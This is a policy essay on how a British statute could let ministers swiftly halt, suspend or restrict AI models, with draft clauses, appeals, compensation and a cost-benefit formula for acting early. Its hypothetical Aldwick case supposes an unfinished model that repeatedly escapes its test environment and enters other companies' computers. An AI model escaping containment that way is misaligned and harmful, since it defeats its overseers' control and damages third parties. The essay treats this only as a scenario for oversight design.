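A legislature can give other governments some assurance about what ministers will do without taking away the ministers' discretion. The interest.co.nz article points out that when Congress limited the president's trade powers, other countries could learn what to expect by reading the statutes. An AI law could similarly set out which measures a government could take and require ministers to announce by a fixed deadline whether they would take them. Other governments would then find out within days who had refused, but they would still have to make their own first decisions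 without knowing what the others would do.

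## What would a workable statute contain?

A workable statute would let a minister act within a day of a recommendation, but only with measures that Parliament had listed in advance. Most of the minister's orders would lapse after a week unless both Houses approved them. The outline below is an original illustration for Britain that no government or campaign group has proposed, and its deadlines are suggestions. Most of its clauses have precedents in the laws on sanctions, public health and civil emergencies.

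1. The Act recognises one international body by name. If the body's voting rules change, recognition ends until both Houses approve it again.
2. A recommendation counts only if it is in writing, identifies the company and the model or training run, and asks for a measure on the Act's list. The body must also supply its evidence, any dissenting opinions, and its estimate of the chance that the danger is real.
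3. Before making an order, the minister must consult the AI Security Institute. The minister must then find in writing that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger, and that no milder measure would be enough. Keeping the order in force beyond seven days requires stronger evidence.
4. An order may require a company to report information, restrict access to a model, suspend the model or halt a training run. Ministers may not use another law to do these things for the same reason. A company that disobeys faces a daily fine.
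5. The minister must hear from the company first, unless waiting would be dangerous. In that case the minister explains why in writing and hears the company within 48 hours.
6. The order takes effect when the company receives it. Unless it only requires reporting, it lapses after seven days without the approval of both Houses, which must return from a recess to vote.
7. An approved order expires on a fixed date, and renewing it takes a new finding and a new vote. The minister must cancel it earlier if the danger has passed.
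8. The company may appeal to the High Court, which must hear the case within seven days. The judge can see all the evidence and decides independently whether it was strong enough. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.
9. If the evidence was not strong enough, the state compensates the company and its customers for their direct losses, up to a limit.
10. The Act expires after five years unless Parliament renews it by a new Act. Either House can end recognition of the body sooner by a resolution.

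An American version would need a different tenth clause, because after *Chadha* a resolution of one chamber cannot end a legal power. The statute would have to rely on the expiry date to end it. Congress would also need more than seven days to approve an order.

### Recognising a body that does not exist yet

Parliament could pass the Act before a suitable body exists and let both Houses add the name later, but members would be voting for the main powers without knowing whose advice would trigger them. In the interim, the Act could recognise a joint finding by the testing institutes of two countries. The same rule would be a useful fallback if the international body later deadlocked. A joint finding would not be possible if only one institute had access to the model.

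The testers may depend on the companies whose models they test. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. To be valid under the second clause, a recommendation should therefore also state who chose the testers and who paid them.

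### Writing an order that works

The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives has a good list of what an order must contain. The Secretary of Commerce would have to describe the conduct that creates the risk, set a timetable for compliance and state the conditions for lifting the order. If the company could fix the problem, the order would also have to describe how, which the June 2026 letter to Anthropic failed to do.

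An order that names one model is easy to evade, since the company could retrain the model slightly and release it under another name. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by extending an order to modified versions, including those the developer has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models. An order also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, unless it provides otherwise. A British Act should copy the rule on modified versions. The rule on later models is more doubtful, because the developer might have removed the dangerous ability from the successor. It would be fairer to make the minister name the successor and produce evidence about it.

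The orders also have to be technically possible. CalMatters reports that the California panel wants developers of large systems to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. A British Act should require developers to show that they can apply partial restrictions too.

### Matching the measure to the evidence

A workable statute would require only reasonable suspicion for the first week, because evidence is usually limited at the start of an emergency. After that, orders for stronger measures would require better evidence and expire sooner.

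| Measure | Evidence needed after the first week | Longest period before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a training run or test results | A valid recommendation | 12 months |
| Restricting access to one function or group of users | One documented test that the AI Security Institute has checked | 90 days |
| Suspending a model for all users | A result that the institute has reproduced | 30 days |
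| Halting a training run | A result that institutes in two countries have reproduced | 14 days |

Ministers would have several options between a restriction and a full suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, asks officials to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model's output, reduce its computing power or disable a single capability. Companies might also have to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would be especially useful to a hospital that relied on a suspended model. Instead of halting a training run, ministers could let it continue but forbid the company to use the model to design its successor. The California plan includes a power to limit such use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

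It is debatable whether halting a training run should need the strongest evidence. A company can usually resume a run from its last saved copy, and no customer loses a service, so suspending a public model may do more damage. But nobody outside the company has used an unfinished model, so the case for halting its training will often rest on a prediction of what it will be able to do. A halt also stops harmless work. A legislature that thought interrupting customers' service was worse than delaying a training run could reasonably swap the last two rows.

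Two institutes could test an unfinished model within a week only if both could examine it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would require states to give the international agency saved copies of models during monitored training runs. Sending such copies to several countries would increase the risk of theft, so it would be safer for the foreign testers to work at the company's site.

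### Appeals and compensation

The California proposal, which needs legislation to take effect, handles appeals much as the illustrative Act does. State officials could halt a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophic harm. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. After each shutdown, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its safety guidance. Britain should also require this follow-up, but give the job to someone outside the minister's department.

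The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a company that asks for an order to be lifted. That is reasonable for a 90-day order, but a training halt under the illustrative Act lasts only 14 days, so a three-day deadline would be more suitable. An American court could cancel a final order under the FRONTIER Act only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Under the illustrative Act, the judge would decide whether the evidence reached the required level, which gives the company a better chance of correcting a mistake.

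Neither American bill provides for compensation, but there are good reasons to include it. A company is more likely to obey first and argue later if it can recover its losses, and a government that may have to pay has a reason to check the evidence. However, a minister might hesitate over a real threat because the compensation could be enormous. The ninth clause reduces that risk by limiting compensation to costs that a company can document, such as idle computers and refunds to customers, and excluding the profits it hoped to make. The Treasury should pay, so that the minister who signs the order does not have to protect a departmental budget.

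### One recommendation under four designs

Suppose a company called Aldwick is training a model near Leeds, and the run has 60 days left. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, while Parliament is sitting, the international body recommends a halt. Its inspectors have found that the unfinished model has repeatedly left its test environment and entered other companies' computers. Aldwick replies that a contractor had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake and that the problem is solved.

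If ministers have no power to order a halt, they need an ordinary statute. On the normal timetable, the run would end before the bill passed. An emergency bill might take 21 days to prepare and pass, a little slower than the British Steel Act and much faster than the data retention law of 2014. Ministers could ask Aldwick to pause in the meantime. Many companies would agree, but one that believed it was about to overtake a competitor might not.

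Under a guaranteed vote, the minister's order has to wait for both Houses. If the minister takes a day to check the evidence and the Houses have three days to vote, the halt begins on Friday morning. Members would debate technical and partly secret evidence with little time to prepare. Aldwick would also know for three days that an order was probably coming, and could use that time to copy the model to a computer abroad.

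The illustrative Act uses the made affirmative procedure. The minister consults the AI Security Institute on Monday and signs the order, which takes effect by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Both Houses then have until the following Tuesday to approve it. By then the institutes should have repeated the inspectors' tests, so members would vote with better evidence than they would have had on Thursday.

With automatic incorporation, the duty to stop begins when the body publishes its recommendation, and Aldwick might need an hour to comply. The halt begins 23 hours sooner than under the made affirmative procedure, but nobody in Britain has checked the recommendation. If Aldwick had two training runs in the same building and the body had named the wrong one, the company would have to stop the harmless run while the dangerous one continued. A phone call from the institute would probably have caught the mistake.

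| Design | Time until the halt begins | Who can stop it beforehand | Who can stop it afterwards | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | 21 days for an emergency bill, over ten weeks normally | Ministers or Parliament | Parliament by a new Act, or ministers if the Act lets them | Ministers and the members who voted for the Act |
| Guaranteed vote | 4 days | The minister or either House | The minister or a court | The minister and the members who approved the order |
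| Made affirmative order | 1 day | The minister | Either House within a week, the minister or a court | The minister |
| Automatic incorporation | 1 hour | Only the international body | Both Houses if ministers propose it, or a court if the Act allows an appeal | Nobody clearly, since the body only advised and no minister decided |

The made affirmative order is nearly as fast as the fastest option and still leaves one person responsible. A guaranteed vote is better for a lasting change, such as adding a new measure to the Act, because waiting three more days would make little difference.

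### When does acting early pay?

The choice between acting at once and waiting depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be true. Let *p* be that chance, *h* the harm that an order avoids each day, and *d* the number of days that acting early saves. If the alarm is true, acting early avoids harm of *h* × *d*. If it is false, the order costs *c* a day for the *r* days until a review ends it. Acting early therefore pays when

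*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

The two sides are equal when *p* = *cr* / (*hd* + *cr*), which is the break-even chance.

In the Aldwick case, a made affirmative order takes effect 20 days before an emergency Act would, so *d* is 20. Suppose that each day's halt costs one unit if the alarm is false (*c* = 1) and avoids five units of harm if it is true (*h* = 5). These values are invented. A true alarm then makes early action worth 100 units. With a review after 28 days, a false alarm costs 28 units, and the break-even chance is 28/128, or about 22 percent. With a review after seven days it is 7/107, or about 6.5 percent. A government that reviews its orders quickly can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence. (The two periods are the approval deadlines in the British health law and the Civil Contingencies Act.)

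The result changes with the other numbers too.

| Situation | Break-even chance with a 7-day review | Break-even chance with a 28-day review |
|---|---|---|
| The Aldwick case | 6.5% | 22% |
| A bill is ready, so acting early saves only 4 days | 26% | 58% |
| The order suspends a widely used model, at a cost of 10 units a day | 41% | 74% |
| The order blocks one function, avoiding 4 units of harm a day and costing 0.2 | 1.7% | 6.5% |

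The last two rows support the graded standards of evidence in the illustrative Act. Blocking one function prevents slightly less harm than a full suspension but does far less damage if the alarm is false, so a minister can order it on weaker evidence.

The wait for a statute could be much longer in the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will make the timing of any AI law uncertain. If a bill would take 100 days longer than an order, the break-even chance is under 6 percent, even with a 30-day review.

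The same method can test whether the extra speed of automatic incorporation is worth losing the minister's check. Automatic incorporation takes effect roughly a day sooner than the minister's order, which is worth five units if the alarm is true. Suppose the minister's check would catch half of all false alarms, and the rest would last seven days under either design. Automatic incorporation is then better only if 5*p* is greater than 3.5 × (1 − *p*), so more than about 41 percent of alarms must be true. A minister might also reject some true alarms, which would lower that figure.

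### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that harm builds up daily and stops when the order begins. An AI model could instead cause a single irreversible loss, for example if a thief copied its weights. If waiting for a bill always added a loss of 1,000 units when the alarm was true, the break-even chance with a 28-day review would fall from 22 percent to about 2.5 percent. By this reasoning, an official could justify almost any order by describing a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely. The illustrative Act therefore requires evidence that the danger is real and does not let the minister rely on its size alone.

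Mistaken orders can also do permanent damage. If customers left Aldwick for good and the company lost another 50 units after the order ended, the break-even chance with a seven-day review would rise from 6.5 to 36 percent. Even a correct order deprives people of whatever benefits the model provided, so *h* should be the harm avoided minus those benefits. *h* should also be lower if the company can continue the same work in another country.

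Misuse of the power is harder to quantify. The calculation requires a neutral estimate of *p*, but a minister who wanted to punish a critic would claim that the danger was likely. This is harder to do if the estimate comes from the international body, although that body may also be biased or overconfident. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which they gave a 30 percent chance, but an AI body might issue only a handful of alarms in a decade, too few to show whether its estimates were reliable. The formula also counts only formal orders, so it leaves out companies that give in to a threat.
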